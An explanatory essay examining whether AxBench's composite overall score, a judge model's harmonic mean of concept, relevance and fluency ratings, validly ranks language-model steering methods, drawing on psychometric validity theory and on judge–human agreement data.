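# The construct validity of composite scores used to rank model steering methods

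## Steering methods and the score that ranks them

Steering a language model means pushing its output towards a chosen concept or behaviour. Some techniques add a sentence to the prompt, some retrain part of the model, and some change the network's activations while it generates text. Developers want this control for safety and style. Interpretability researchers also use steering to test whether they have found the direction that represents a concept inside the network. If they have, pushing the activations along that direction should bring the concept into the text.

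Dozens of steering methods now exist, and since early 2025 researchers have often ranked them by a single score. A second language model, the judge, gives each steered response separate ratings for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. A formula combines the three ratings into a score between 0 and 2. Judging whether a higher score means better steering requires some knowledge of how the methods work and where the score comes from.

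### A model fixed on a bridge

The best-known example of steering dates from May 2024, when the AI company Anthropic put an altered version of its model Claude 3 Sonnet online for 24 hours. The announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, explains that researchers found a combination of neurons that activates when the model reads about the Golden Gate Bridge or sees a picture of it, and then turned up the strength of that activation. When asked how to spend $10, the altered model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It answered a request for a love story with a tale about a car eager to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

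Both replies mention the bridge, still respond to the request, and are presumably readable English, which are the three things the judge rates.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, the activations (2,304 per layer in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model). Activation steering changes these numbers while the model writes. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, give the common form:

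A′ = A + αz

Here A is the list of activations at some layer, z is a fixed list of the same length (the steering vector), and α is the steering strength. The same αz is added at every token. At α = 0 the model is unchanged. With a small α, the reply may not mention the bridge at all, and a very large α can push the activations so far from their usual range that the model no longer writes in sentences.

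The methods differ mainly in where z comes from, or in doing without it.

- Difference-in-means vectors (DiffMean). Run the model on texts that contain the concept and on texts that do not, average the activations of each group, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is z.

- Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, with only a few in use at a time. Many of the directions match a recognisable concept, and another language model usually writes a label for each. To steer, pick the direction whose label fits. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from an SAE.

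- Learned interventions. Here training finds the change to the activations. ReFT-r1 learns one direction that has to serve both for detecting the concept and for producing it. LoReFT learns a small subspace, so it can move the activations along several directions at once.

- Prompting. A language model turns the concept into a short steering text, which goes in front of the user's instruction. Nothing inside the model changes by hand.

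- Finetuning. Further training on examples changes the model's weights, either all of them or, in the cheaper version called LoRA, through a small trainable addition to each weight matrix.

Heyman and Vandeputte use "steering" only for methods that don't change the model's weights, but the main benchmark also ranks finetuning, so the wider sense is more useful here.

### How AxBench turns a response into a score

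Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced that benchmark in *AxBench*, which they posted in January 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML later that year. They argued that nobody could compare the existing proposals directly, so they fixed the concepts, models, instructions and judge, and ran every proposal through the same procedure.

Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from the labels of GemmaScope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 examples, half with the concept and half without, to train the methods that need data. The steered models are Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with about 2 and 9 billion weights. The interventions act at layer 10 or 20 of the smaller model and at layer 20 or 31 of the larger, which makes four settings. The test instructions come from AlpacaEval, a public set of everyday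 requests to chat models. The task is hard because these instructions were not written with the concepts in mind. As with the $10 question, the model has to bring in something nobody asked about and still answer.

Take one response by the SAE method, in the setting with the larger model at layer 20. The program adds the SAE direction to the activations, and the model answers an instruction in at most 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, then assigns a concept rating, a relevance rating and a fluency rating, each of them 0, 1 or 2. (Wu and colleagues call the second one the instruct score.) One of their printed SAE samples received 1, 1 and 2. The overall score of a response is the harmonic mean of its ratings, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

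3 / (1/1 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.2

A printed sample from a prompted model received ratings of 1, 2 and 2, which give an overall score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0.

The 1.2 is then averaged with other scores. The benchmark uses ten instructions per concept, first five to choose the steering strength and then five to produce the responses that count toward the result. Stanford NLP's *AxBench* code page documents the same order. The mean score of those responses across all 500 concepts gives one cell of the results table, which is 0.191 for the SAE method in this setting. The figure people quote, 0.165, is the mean of the method's four cells.

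### The ranking of early 2025

Wu and colleagues reported these averages for some of the main methods. The models are now old, so the figures are best read as a starting point for the field.

| Method | What it changes | Average overall score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, within a learned subspace | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one learned direction | 0.543 |
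| DiffMean | Activations, along a difference of averages | 0.239 |
| SAE | Activations, along a dictionary direction | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Activations, along a classifier's direction | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues found that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Prompting ranked first, and DiffMean, which just subtracts one average from another, beat the SAE features. This was unwelcome news for researchers who had put much of their effort into SAEs and had Golden Gate Claude as their showpiece.

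The same benchmark has a second task, detecting whether a text contains the concept, and the methods rank very differently on it. DiffMean leads Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* with 0.942 and the linear probe is second with 0.940, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The probe is almost the best of the listed methods at recognising a concept but the worst at steering towards it. Finding a direction that correlates with a concept is evidently a separate problem from finding one that produces it, so a steering score needs its own justification, independent of the detection results.

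A response with no zero ratings scores at least 1 (three ratings of 1) and at most 2. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at most 16.5% of the SAE responses avoided a zero, and at least 83.5% scored zero. The share that avoided a zero is between 12% and 24% for DiffMean and between 27% and 54% for ReFT-r1. Because these ranges do not overlap, ReFT-r1 must have avoided a zero more often than DiffMean. Its average score was also higher than DiffMean's in each of the four settings, by between 0.24 and 0.34.

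The total does not show why the other responses failed. A DiffMean response would score 0 if it gave good advice about the $10 but never mentioned the bridge, and it would also score 0 if it repeated the word "bridge" for 128 tokens.

### The same score in late 2026

Newer methods have since been added to Stanford NLP's steering leaderboard. The top entry is HyperSteer, a network that generates a steering vector from a written description of the concept, with an average of 0.917 against 0.894 for prompting. HyperSteer has results in only two of the four settings, though, and prompting averages 0.903 in those two, so HyperSteer's lead on the same settings is about 0.014. The order can also depend on the setting. RePS, which learns its intervention from preferences between responses, averages only 0.720 but beats prompting on the smaller model at layer 10 (0.756 against 0.698). All these figures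 are overall scores, although the leaderboard mislabels them as a "win rate", which could not exceed 1 as some of its values do.

Heyman and Vandeputte took a different approach to closing the gap with prompting. They measured how a steering prompt changes the activations and found strong effects at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas the usual αz is the same at every token. Their method learns how strongly to steer at each token, and they report that it compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal of AxBench's verdict on SAEs from May 2026, reports that SAEs perform about as well as LoRA once their features are properly selected and labelled. The dispute is about how to get a high score, and both sides accept the benchmark as the way to settle it.

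Some work that is not mainly about steering also uses the score. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026), which studies the geometry of concepts inside models, reports the same kind of total to check its difference-in-means vectors.

Other researchers keep the ratings but rely less on the overall score. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compare 23 methods on 15 metrics. They use what they call an AxBench-style Overall to choose a steering strength for their tests of generalisation and data dependence, but do not include it among the 15 metrics. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, use the same three ratings and plot the concept rating against the harmonic mean of the other two, so that readers can see how much quality each method loses in exchange for its steering.

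As papers have reused the term, "overall score" has come to refer to different quantities. The geometry study uses a Gemini model as its judge and reports each vector's best score across all the strengths it tried, without evaluating on a held-out half. Its scores have the same formula and range as AxBench's, but comparing them directly would be unwise.

Models can score above zero without any steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports scores for unsteered models over 50 AxBench concepts: 0.164 for a Llama model, 0.159 for a Qwen and 0.169 for a Gemma. Some ordinary answers evidently contain the concept by chance, or the judge scores them as if they did. The models and concepts differ from those of Wu and colleagues, so the figures do not carry over exactly. But if the unsteered Gemma 2 models scored about the same, the SAE average of 0.165 would reflect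 almost no steering. DiffMean's 0.239 would be a gain of less than 0.1, and ReFT-r1's 0.543 a gain of nearly 0.4. The order of the methods would stand, but ReFT-r1's gain would be about five times DiffMean's, although its score is only a little more than twice as high.

### What the comparison has to assume

Psychologists and educational testers have long worked with scores like this, and their terms apply here. A construct is the property that a score is meant to measure but that nobody observes directly, in this case how well a method steers. A composite is a score calculated from several measurements, such as the overall score, which combines three ratings.

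A score is reliable if the same response gets about the same score from another judge, or from the same judge on another day. Its construct validity is how far evidence and theory support reading it as a measure of the construct. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, a program that counts the word "bridge" would always return the same number for the same text, but it would give its highest score to a page that only repeats that word.

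What, then, would have to be true for 0.543 against 0.239 to mean that ReFT-r1 steers better than DiffMean? The inference seems to need at least these premises:

1. Steering well is one property, or close enough to one, and the presence of the concept, relevance and fluency are what it consists of.

2. The judge's ratings follow those three qualities in the text, and do so equally well for the outputs of both methods.

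3. The step from 0 to 1 is worth about as much as the step from 1 to 2, since otherwise averages of the ratings have no clear meaning.

4. The harmonic mean trades the ratings off against each other roughly as someone who wanted a steered model would.

5. Both methods had a fair chance, with a suitable strength and with a concept label that describes what the method was aiming at.

6. Steering did not change anything else about the model that would reverse the verdict, such as its accuracy or its readiness to refuse harmful requests.

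7. Other defensible formulas put the two methods in the same order.

Some comparisons depend on these premises more than others. ReFT-r1 leads DiffMean by 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 2 in all four settings and also receives fewer zeros, so a modest error in the spacing of the ratings is unlikely to reverse their order. The count of zeros still depends on the judge assigning them correctly, and on the rule that a single zero rating reduces a response's whole score to zero. HyperSteer leads prompting by about 0.014, a difference that a small fault in almost any of the seven premises could explain.

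## What a steering score is supposed to measure

Nobody has an independent measure of how well a method steers, so the overall score can't be checked against a definitive standard. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence, and most of the theory of validity came from their attempts to deal with it. This theory helps separate evidence that could support a claim like "ReFT-r1 steers better than DiffMean" from evidence that only looks relevant.

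### Defining a property by what it predicts

An employer who uses a test to hire people can easily check it a year later by comparing their scores with how well they do the job. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with cases where no such measure is good enough. One of its examples is a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test needs no further interpretation if the goal is only to predict sweating, but anyone who says it measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, for instance that it measures academic ambition.

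Researchers can test an interpretation of a score by writing down what else should be true if the interpretation is right. If a test measures anxiety, people with high scores should strike their friends as tense and also score high on existing anxiety scales, while social class should make little difference to scores. Cronbach and Meehl called a set of such relations a nomological network, and held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in one. Each confirmed prediction gives the interpretation some support, and varied predictions support it more than similar ones.

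A network for "steers well" might include these predictions:

- A vector with no information about the concept should score no better than the unsteered model.

- As the steering strength rises from zero, the score should go up, and then come down once the text deteriorates.

- Text steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge should score well when the judge looks for the bridge and badly when it looks for chess.

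- People who compare the outputs of two methods, without knowing which is which, should usually prefer the method with the higher score.

The comparison of 23 methods by Yang and colleagues includes a control suited to testing the first prediction. The control splits the training examples at random before computing a DiffMean vector, so the two groups no longer differ in whether they contain the concept. If this vector scored well, Cronbach and Meehl's account would allow three explanations: the score does not measure steering, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was faulty. The result alone would not show which explanation is correct.

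This kind of evidence can persuade only people who mean the same thing by the construct. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same finding can support a test for the first and count against it for the second. Steering research already has a similar disagreement. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) adopts the AxBench score but describes it as a geometric mean and its second rating as the model's ability to fulfil the request. The choice of mean matters little for a response with ratings of 1, 1 and 2, which would get about 1.26 instead of 1.2. The other difference is larger, because AxBench's judge rates only how closely the response relates to the topic. A reply that discusses ten-dollar bills but never recommends a way to spend one is on topic without fulfilling the request.

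Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that even in psychology few researchers carry out the 1955 programme, and that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown as a result.

### What a score can miss and what can leak into it

Forty years after Cronbach and Meehl, the psychologist Samuel Messick named two main threats to a score's validity in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. Construct underrepresentation means that the test is too narrow and misses part of the property. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something outside the property affects the scores. It can make a test too hard for some people, as when a physics exam demands unusually good reading, or too easy, as when a reading test uses a passage that some pupils already know.

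Both threats apply to the overall score. Yang and colleagues point out that AxBench measures side effects only in instruction following and fluency. A method would lose no points if its vector also made the model worse at arithmetic. The score also contains irrelevant variance, since unsteered models already score around 0.16 and a method can therefore get points without steering anything.

Wrong labels are a harder case, because whether they make the measurement faulty depends on the claim being made. Suppose that an SAE direction produces talk of suspension cables, but its label says "bridges". Steering with it has exactly the direction's real effect, and the judge gives it a 0. Messick discusses a parallel from mathematics teaching, where skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belong to the broader "mathematical power" that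 American teachers wanted to assess. If the claim is about SAE directions, bad labels contaminate the score, but if it is about the procedure a developer would follow, which is to look up a label and steer with its direction, the score should reflect them. Some of the argument over SAEs on AxBench may come from people having different claims in mind.

### From a response to a decision

This literature lists more kinds of evidence than anyone can collect. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the professional standards for testing explained how to gather each kind of evidence but gave little guidance on choosing among them.

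His solution has two stages. First, write out the interpretive argument, meaning every inference and assumption that leads from the score to the conclusion. Then build the validity argument, which evaluates that chain, and spend the most effort on its most doubtful assumptions. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, discusses four common types of inference: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision rules. For the claim "method A steers better than method B", the chain could look like this:

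| Step | What one infers | Evidence the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Response to rating | The judge's 0, 1 or 2 reflects a quality of the text | Agreement with human raters, separately for A and B; tests with edited texts |
| Ratings to overall score | A higher total means a better combination of the three qualities | Grounds for doing arithmetic on the ratings; a defence of the formula against its rivals |
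| Score to other concepts and prompts | A would also beat B outside the test | A large random sample of concepts; results for other kinds of concept, prompt and model |
| Score to use | Someone who wants a steered model should choose A | Side effects and costs; a comparison of A and B in the actual job |

Evidence for the first step, from response to rating, usually comes from comparing the judge with people. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports such a check for a judge that sorts steered responses into three classes: normal, related to the target concept, and corrupted. A human annotator sorted a sample of the same responses, and the judge's labels were 94% accurate. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the only annotator followed the same protocol and definitions as the judge, and the sample held only 26 concept-related items.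 The check shows that a model can apply those definitions much as a person would, but the judging task differed from AxBench's three ratings.

A ranking also requires that the judge's errors not favour either method. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) notes that two sets of scores can rank manuscripts similarly even if one set is systematically higher. With the harmonic mean, however, a judge that is equally generous to every response can still distort the ranking. Suppose the judge gives a concept rating of 1 whenever the concept is missing. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the bridge goes from 0, 2, 2 to 1, 2, 2, and its overall score rises from 0 to 1.5. An unreadable response full of bridges stays at 0. The error would help methods that steer too weakly and do nothing for methods that steer too hard, even though the judge applies the same rule to both.

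Edited texts provide a more direct test. *A Judge Should Know What Changed (2026)* defines a judge's construct validity using two classes of edits, roughly those that should move the verdict in a known direction and those that should not change it. It reports one value for each class and argues against merging them. The study covers seven judges in four domains, and human annotators decided which way each edit should move the verdict. For steering, one could insert a sentence about the bridge into a finished answer and see whether the concept rating rises, then change only the layout and see whether the rating stays the same.

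The step from ratings to an overall score is easy to overlook. Messick noticed that Kane overlooked it in a 1992 example about a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Kane examined seven assumptions, but not the one behind the total score, that good performance on some algebra skills can make up for poor performance on others. A school might do better with a minimum requirement for each skill. The way a test combines its parts should match what is known about how the parts of the property fit together, a principle called structural fidelity.

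This objection applies less to AxBench than to an ordinary sum, because a single 0 makes the whole score 0. Above that minimum, a high rating can still make up for a low one. Ratings of 1, 2, 2 and 2, 1, 2 both give 1.5, so a faint mention of the bridge in a fully relevant answer scores the same as a vivid one in a loosely relevant answer. Treating these answers as equally good needs justification. Combining the ratings this way also assumes that 0, 1 and 2 are quantities that can be averaged, not just ordered labels.

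**Generalizing from the score to other concepts and prompts.** According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a benchmark result holds for new cases of the same kind if the test data are independent of the methods under test, drawn independently from one distribution, and plentiful. For concepts, AxBench meets the last two conditions fairly well, with 500 sampled from GemmaScope's labels. This supports conclusions about other labels in the same collection.

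Applying a steering score to concepts outside the collection it was measured on is extrapolation, and more data of the same kind will not justify it. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark called SteerEval, objects that AxBench takes its concepts from descriptions of SAE features rather than from explicit definitions of behaviour. For example, a method that is good at making a model mention bridges may or may not be good at making it polite.

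Robustness to changes in the prompts needs a separate test. Yang and colleagues average the gain in overall score over the unsteered model across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, then divide it by the gain in English. A value of 1 means that the whole gain carries over. Because the measure uses gains, a method is not penalized just because the model is weaker in Korean. They found that outputs often still express the concept when the prompts differ from those used in training, but that relevance and fluency tend to suffer more.

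The last step, from score to use, introduces a purpose. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that support for what a score means is separate from support for using it, and that calling both "validity" has confused them. In steering, prompting's first-place rank hardly matters to an interpretability researcher who is testing a direction, since prompting doesn't find one. It matters a lot to a developer choosing how to build a product, who also cares about each method's cost and the damage it does to the model's other behavior.

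Writing out the chain makes it easier to see what evidence to collect next. Testing ReFT-r1 and DiffMean on another 500 GemmaScope labels would strengthen a step that is already fairly strong. A few hundred human ratings of both methods' outputs would probably be more useful.

### One cause or three ingredients

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argued that validity theory had become needlessly complicated. It proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand. On this account, correlations with other attributes are irrelevant to validity, and validation research should study how the attribute affects the score. The idea still has supporters, including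 Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, who also propose a causal concept of validity in *Rethinking psychological measurement*.

AxBench's separate ratings fit this account quite well. The bridge is either in the text or not, and its presence should raise the concept rating, which researchers can test by editing the text. The overall score is harder to fit, because it would be valid in this sense only if steering quality were an attribute that exists apart from the three ratings and causes them.

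Psychometricians distinguish between reflective and formative models, and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains the distinction for an AI audience. In a reflective model, the construct causes the values of the indicators, as anxiety might cause both sweaty palms and a racing heart. In a formative model, the construct is a weighted score of the indicators. For example, a flat-hunter's score that combines low rent, floor space and a short commute is formative, because no hidden "flat quality" makes a flat both cheap and large. Large flats tend to cost more.

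The overall score can arguably be treated as reflective. A badly chosen vector at high strength can spoil a response in every respect, while a well-chosen one may introduce the concept with little damage. The three average ratings could therefore rise and fall together across methods, as if one underlying quality were driving them.

The formative reading still seems right, for two reasons. First, steering strength, the obvious common cause, pushes the ratings in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues found that the effect on the concept and the side effects generally increase together as the strength goes up. Second, the indicators aren't interchangeable, which *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) recommends checking. If you drop one of several good questions about anxiety, the rest still measure anxiety, only less precisely. If you drop the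 concept rating from the overall score, the score no longer measures steering, and the unsteered model ranks near the top because its answers are relevant and fluent.

This matters because a common kind of evidence stops working. Test developers often report internal consistency, which is how strongly the parts of a test correlate with each other. The usual coefficient, Cronbach's alpha, normally lies between 0 and 1, and a high value suggests that the parts share a common source. Here is an invented example with one vector at four strengths:

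| Strength | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| High | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The concept and relevance ratings correlate at −0.82, and Cronbach's alpha is about −1.9. These values would be very poor for a personality questionnaire, but the overall score behaves sensibly, peaking between too little steering and too much. If two rewordings of the concept question replaced relevance and fluency, alpha would probably be close to 1, but 128 tokens of "bridge" would get full marks. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency can lower validity, and that it supports a test only if the theory of the construct calls for it.

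Other composites in AI do need parts that agree. The overall ranking on a general leaderboard usually rests on the assumption that a broader capability underlies the separate benchmark results. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested this assumption on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard by comparing six structures. They settled on one with a general factor plus a specific factor for each benchmark, although none of the six explained all the dependence between test questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined a composite of three refusal benchmarks and found an average correlation of −0.18 between its parts. Reversing the direction of one score improved the composite. The paper warns that estimating an incoherent composite more efficiently does not make it coherent.

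That warning applies to a total that stands for one ability. It doesn't apply to steering, where reversing a rating would make no sense because people want both the concept and fluency, even when more of one tends to mean less of the other. But a formative total has a different weakness. If no underlying quality produces the ratings, no fact about such a quality can determine the weights. Someone has to decide how much weight to give a fluent sentence compared with a clear mention of the bridge, and weighting the two equally is also a decision. Messick held that validity judgments are value judgments in any case, and recommended making several sets of values explicit so that people could debate them.

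Data can help set the weights in a composite score. One could show people pairs of steered responses, record which they prefer, and choose the weights that best predict their choices. The weights would reflect what those people value, and a different group, or the same group judging responses for a different task, might want different weights.

Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the causal account and the argument-based account as complementary, the first as a view of what validity is and the second as a way to find out what a score supports. For steering, each of the three ratings can meet the causal standard, because it should respond to something in the text, but the overall score needs an argument that a particular user wants these three qualities in these proportions.

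### Does a ranking need a construct?

Concern about validity extends well beyond steering. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading machine learning and natural language processing conferences, with the help of 29 experts. It found recurring problems in how benchmarks treat the phenomenon they are meant to measure, the tasks and the scoring metrics that weaken the resulting claims, and it made eight recommendations. For AxBench, the phenomenon would be steering well, the task would be working an unrequested concept into an everyday answer, and the metric would be the harmonic mean.

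A review on that scale shows that such problems are common, but it doesn't settle what any one benchmark can support. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that somebody wants to make. A claim about a criterion, which can be measured directly, needs less evidence than a claim about a construct. The paper distinguishes five forms of validity (content, criterion, construct, external and consequential) and argues that different claims depend most on different forms. A benchmark may support a narrow claim even if it doesn't support a broader one. In one of the paper's examples, high accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, is good evidence of performance on similar multiple-choice questions but much weaker evidence of general reasoning.

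The same can be done for steering, with claims of increasing ambition:

1. On new concepts from the same list, A will again get a higher average overall score than B. This is a claim about a criterion, and it mostly needs good coverage and results that generalise.

2. Developers who try both methods will prefer A. This is also a criterion, but a different one from the score, so somebody has to show that the score predicts it.

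3. A gives better control over what the model writes. This is a claim about a construct, and it needs the kind of network that Cronbach and Meehl described.

A practical researcher might reply that the third claim is unnecessary. Benchmarks exist to help people choose between methods and to show whether a field is progressing, and a ranking can do both without a theory of steering quality. Salaudeen and colleagues have some sympathy with this view. They cite earlier work arguing that a test can be valid for a practical purpose even if its construct is poorly defined, and they note that methods that improve results across several benchmarks also tend to do better on new tasks. AxBench has arguably been useful in this way, since it gave SAE researchers a clear problem to work on.

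The reply is a good one, but without the construct it depends entirely on the second claim, and a ranking is useful only if it agrees with some outcome that people care about. That agreement can't be assumed. Yang and colleagues observe that some activation steering methods beat prompting on existing benchmarks, but in their own broader comparison, no such method achieved a stronger concept effect than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. A developer who relied on the existing benchmarks could easily choose a method that the broader comparison would count against. To test the useful-ranking defence, researchers would need to compare the ranking with the order given by an outside outcome, such as developers' blind choices between outputs on concepts that played no part in tuning. This would be considerably easier than validating the construct, because only the order would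 have to match.

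## The three ratings and the judge that gives them

The AxBench program sends every response to the judge, GPT-4o-mini, three times, with a different prompt each time. The judge reads the concept and the response for the concept rating, the instruction and the response for the relevance rating, and only the response for the fluency rating. It writes a short explanation before each rating. Yang and colleagues, who use the same three ratings, write them as C(y, c), I(y, x) and F(y), where y is the response, c the concept and x the instruction.

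Wu and colleagues chose separate prompts because a judge that had to rate everything at once tended to ignore a missing concept, so a good ordinary answer could get a good mark without any steering. With separate prompts, a missing concept gets its own rating of 0. But the judge never sees the concept, the instruction and the response together, so it can't assess whether mentioning the bridge was a sensible way to answer the question.

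### What earns a 0, a 1 or a 2

In outline, Wu and colleagues give the judge these rules:

| Rating | What the judge should ignore | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Grammar, coherence, overall quality | The concept is absent | It appears, but only minimally or awkwardly | It appears more fully and fits in smoothly |
| Relevance | Grammar, coherence, how informative the text is | The text has nothing to do with the instruction | The topic is only minimally or indirectly related | The topic is clearly and directly related |
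| Fluency | Completeness, relevance, coherence with the wider context, how informative the text is | The text is incomprehensible or repetitive | It has noticeable errors or awkward phrasing | It is fluent and almost perfect |

The concept prompt contains conflicting instructions. The judge should ignore the quality of the text, yet give an awkward mention only a 1. A concept rating of 1 can therefore mean that the bridge hardly appears, or that it appears prominently in a clumsy sentence. The clumsy sentence may also lose a point for fluency, in which case one flaw lowers the overall score from 2 to 1.2. Losing only one of those points would lower it to 1.5.

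Because the relevance prompt asks only about the topic, a wrong answer on the right topic can earn a 2, and so can an answer that ignores half of the request. Later papers often give the rating a broader name. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, describe AxBench as evaluating "instruction following under concept-steering constraints". Yang and colleagues also classify the rating as instruction following, alongside IFEval, a benchmark that strictly tests whether a model did what its instructions required. Their overall score excludes IFEval, so the only part of instruction following it includes is whether the answer is on topic.

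The name of the fluency rating has a similar problem. The judge has to ignore completeness, which makes sense because the 128-token limit often cuts responses off mid-sentence. But it also has to ignore whether the text fits its context, which is a large part of what people mean by coherence. Steering papers don't always distinguish the two. Jafari and colleagues, for example, evaluate AxBench responses for fluency and another set of texts for coherence, and treat both as measures of output quality.

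### Three ways to spend ten dollars

Here are three invented responses to the $10 question, with the Golden Gate Bridge as the concept and the ratings that the wording of the prompts seems to call for:

| Response | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy a share of the Golden Gate Bridge. The toll booth sells them for ten dollars, and each one pays you a dollar a day." | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
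| "Spend it on the toll for the Golden Gate Bridge. Never spend money on a toll. The bridge is free, and ten dollars is just enough to cross it." | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "Buy a second-hand novel or a good sandwich. The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937." | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

Only the last response contains usable advice, and it gets the lowest score. The first is entirely false and the second contradicts itself twice, but none of the three prompts covers either fault. GPT-4o-mini might still take a point off for the contradictions, since language models don't always follow their instructions, but a developer who wanted useful answers would then be relying on the judge departing from its prompts.

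Jafari and colleagues print two real cases, with ratings from GPT-4o-mini and from a person who worked from the same prompt. The instruction is a question about which drawers to have for clothes, and the concept is scientific terms related to research findings. The first output, from a prompted model, starts with a concession that drawers have little to do with research, then brings in heuristics and cognitive load. The second comes from a model trained with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which uses pairs of better and worse responses. It includes a claim that studies link drawer design to "optimal apparel access". Neither printed passage mentions a specific kind of drawer.

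| Output | Rater | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Judge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Prompted | Person | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| DPO | Judge | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| DPO | Person | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The judge and the person give the same score on four of the six ratings and differ by one point on the other two. Both put the DPO output ahead, the judge by 1.0 and the person by only 0.3. On relevance, the judge's 2 looks like the better reading of the prompt, because the DPO output is about clothes drawers. The person may have taken a point off because the output doesn't answer the question. If so, the two scores differ because the rating was interpreted in two ways, and a more accurate judge would not remove that difference.

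### How far people agree with the judge

Wu and colleagues checked their judge against human ratings. Five people each rated 30 responses, drawn from six methods applied to the larger model at layer 20. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.57 and with the judge's at 0.58 (Pearson correlations, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none). Yang and colleagues repeat both figures without saying which rating they refer to. The judge's ratings could correlate fairly well with people's on the overall score but poorly on relevance.

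These figures might suggest that the judge is as good as it could be. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), which used a judge to score people's work with AI systems, argues that human agreement is the practical ceiling on subjective criteria, since a judge can't reasonably be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other.

The ceiling is higher than that. Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of measurement error, treats each person's rating as a shared opinion plus an independent personal error. If such errors are why two people correlate at only 0.57, a judge who gave exactly the shared opinion would correlate with one person at √0.57, or about 0.75. The same judge would correlate with the average of five people at about 0.93, because averaging reduces the error. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* compares its judge with a consensus of three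 raters but measures human agreement between pairs of individuals. If the two figures were equal, they would overstate how well the judge does relative to a single human rater.

The same calculation in reverse gives an estimate of how strongly GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlate with the raters' shared opinion. If the 0.58 is a correlation with individual raters, the estimate is 0.58 / 0.75, or about 0.77, compared with 0.75 for a typical human rater. If it is a correlation with the average of all five, the estimate falls to about 0.62. At the higher estimate, the judge is about as good as one more human rater, which is respectable, but few people would publish a ranking of methods based on one person's ratings.

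The sample is also small. A correlation of 0.58 from 30 responses has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.78. If the responses were split equally among the six methods, each person saw only five per method, which is far too few to show whether the judge favours one.

People can agree much better than this. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two locally run judges with human ratings of 300 responses. Its nine annotators correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, and no pair fell below 0.939. The task was different, so 0.967 isn't a target for AxBench. But when human ratings are that consistent, a judge's disagreements with them come mostly from the judge. At 0.57, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from the judge and how much from people understanding the question differently.

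*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a later steering study, has a more informative check, although it concerns the quality of analogies. The study compares literal explanations with ones that contain analogies, which the models produced either through steering or because a prompt asked for them. Fifteen people used the judge's rubric to rate the analogies for 30 concepts, without knowing which condition each text came from. Their average scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.76). They also correlated about twice as strongly with the judge's analogy rating as with its ratings of fluency or instruction following. This is evidence that the analogy rating isn't just a general impression of good writing. A similar comparison for AxBench would show whether people's concept ratings follow the judge's concept rating more closely than its relevance and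 fluency ratings.

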